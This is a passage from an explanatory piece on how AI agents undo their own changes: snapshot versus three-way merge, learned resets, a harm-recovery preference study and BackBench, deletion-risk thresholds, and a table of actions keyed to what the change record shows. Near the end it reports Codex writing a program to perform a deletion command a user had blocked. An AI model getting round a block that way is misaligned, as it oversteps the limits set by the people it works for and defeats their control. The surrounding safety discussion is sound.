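Restoring a snapshot to undo an agent's edits can also erase work that other people have since done on the same files. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four short files in which an agent made an edit and someone else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file from the snapshot removed both edits every time. A merge that compared the snapshot, the agent's version and the current version removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

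The same problem occurred in other software, where cleanup removed other people's work. In one test, an undo command for Git removed a colleague's newer change from the project's history and left the agent's change in place. In another, deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a check against that state would have passed. A safer method reversed the agent's edit to a database row only if the row still held the value the agent had written.

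No rollback can make people forget what they have read, so deleting a public post removes only the text. The usual way to correct an e-mail is to send another one. A system can delay sending messages, but Guo and colleagues point out that this only lets the agent cancel them before they are released.

Researchers have also tried training agents to undo their own effects. Waghmare and Sufi cite *Leave no Trace*, a 2017 paper by Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues on *learned resets*, in which an agent learns to return to its starting conditions as well as to do its task. This can keep the agent out of states it can't reliably leave, which offers some protection against irreversible damage such as a broken vase. But a reset also undoes the result of the task, such as a cup of tea, so it suits practice, where nobody needs the result after the attempt.

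### Repairing damage in the way people want

There is usually more than one way to repair harm an agent has done. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of written recovery plans. People generally preferred fast, tightly targeted plans, even if these were less thorough or did less to prevent a recurrence. The raters also scored each plan on whether it went too far, created new harms, kept the user informed and respected the user's choices.

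The raters didn't agree very well. On 130 pairs that two people rated independently, their agreement scored 0.15, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. An agent therefore can't assume that a particular user shares the average preference.

The study also introduced BackBench, a set of 50 computer tasks in which something has already gone wrong, such as a harmful program running or personal data left exposed. The researchers trained a model on the comparisons and used it to choose among several plans proposed by an agent. With this help, the agent scored 120 Elo points higher than it did without it, which is equivalent to people preferring its results in about two-thirds of direct comparisons.

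Preferring quick, targeted repairs is a sensible guard against over-tidying, but it depends on knowing the extent of the damage, so the investigation has to be thorough even if the repair is narrow. In BackBench, the agent starts from a harm that has already been identified. In the university laboratory, the oversight agent's first repair was quick and targeted, and it missed 107 folders.

### Undo only what the record shows

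How sure an agent should be before it deletes a file depends on how much time a mistake would waste. Suppose leaving an unneeded file would waste ten seconds of the user's time, while deleting a needed one would waste five hours of work. Deleting is worthwhile only if the chance that someone needs the file is below about 1 in 1,800, so the agent has to be more than 99.9% sure that nobody does. If it moves the file to a recycle bin instead, so that a mistake wastes only a minute, it needs to be only about 86% sure.

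An agent can rarely be 99.9% sure about an unfamiliar file from its name and contents. It can come much closer if it has a record of creating the file ten minutes earlier. This suggests that an agent should record every change along with what was there before, undo only those changes, and ask or report when the record doesn't show who something belongs to.

| What the record shows | Example | What the agent should do |
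|---|---|---|
| The agent created it, nobody has changed it since, and the result doesn't need it | A temporary test script | Delete it |
| The agent changed it, and it is still as the agent left it | A setting switched off during the task | Restore the old value, unless the user asked for the change |
| Someone else has changed it since | A shared document | Remove only the agent's part, or ask |
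| There is no record of it | An old folder called "backup" | Leave it and mention it in the final report |
| Someone outside has already seen it | An e-mail sent to the wrong customer | Tell the user and suggest a correction |

The compensation stack, which adds a reversing action as each change is made, would produce much of this record automatically. Just before deleting anything, the agent also needs to check the record against the real system, including which folder a name now refers to. In the accidents with $HOME and "~", an instruction in the record to delete the temporary folder would have been correct, but the deletion would still have gone wrong. The record should also be kept where the task can't overwrite it, as Grigorev's case shows.

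In the kitchen, the robot would close the cupboard it opened and put back the milk it took out. It would leave the jug of stock alone, because it has no record of putting the jug there. If the jug were in the way, the robot could ask.

Even a careful agent will sometimes get this wrong, so its access also matters. Grigorev recalls a post about a user who had blocked Codex from running a particular deletion command, and Codex then wrote a short program that did the same thing. He concludes that blocking individual commands isn't enough and that, for anything serious, an agent working on a test system should have no access to the live one. He decided complete separation was too much trouble for his own one-person project, so he turned on the settings that protect the database from deletion, gave the new project its own Terraform state, and relies on the nightly copy for the rest.
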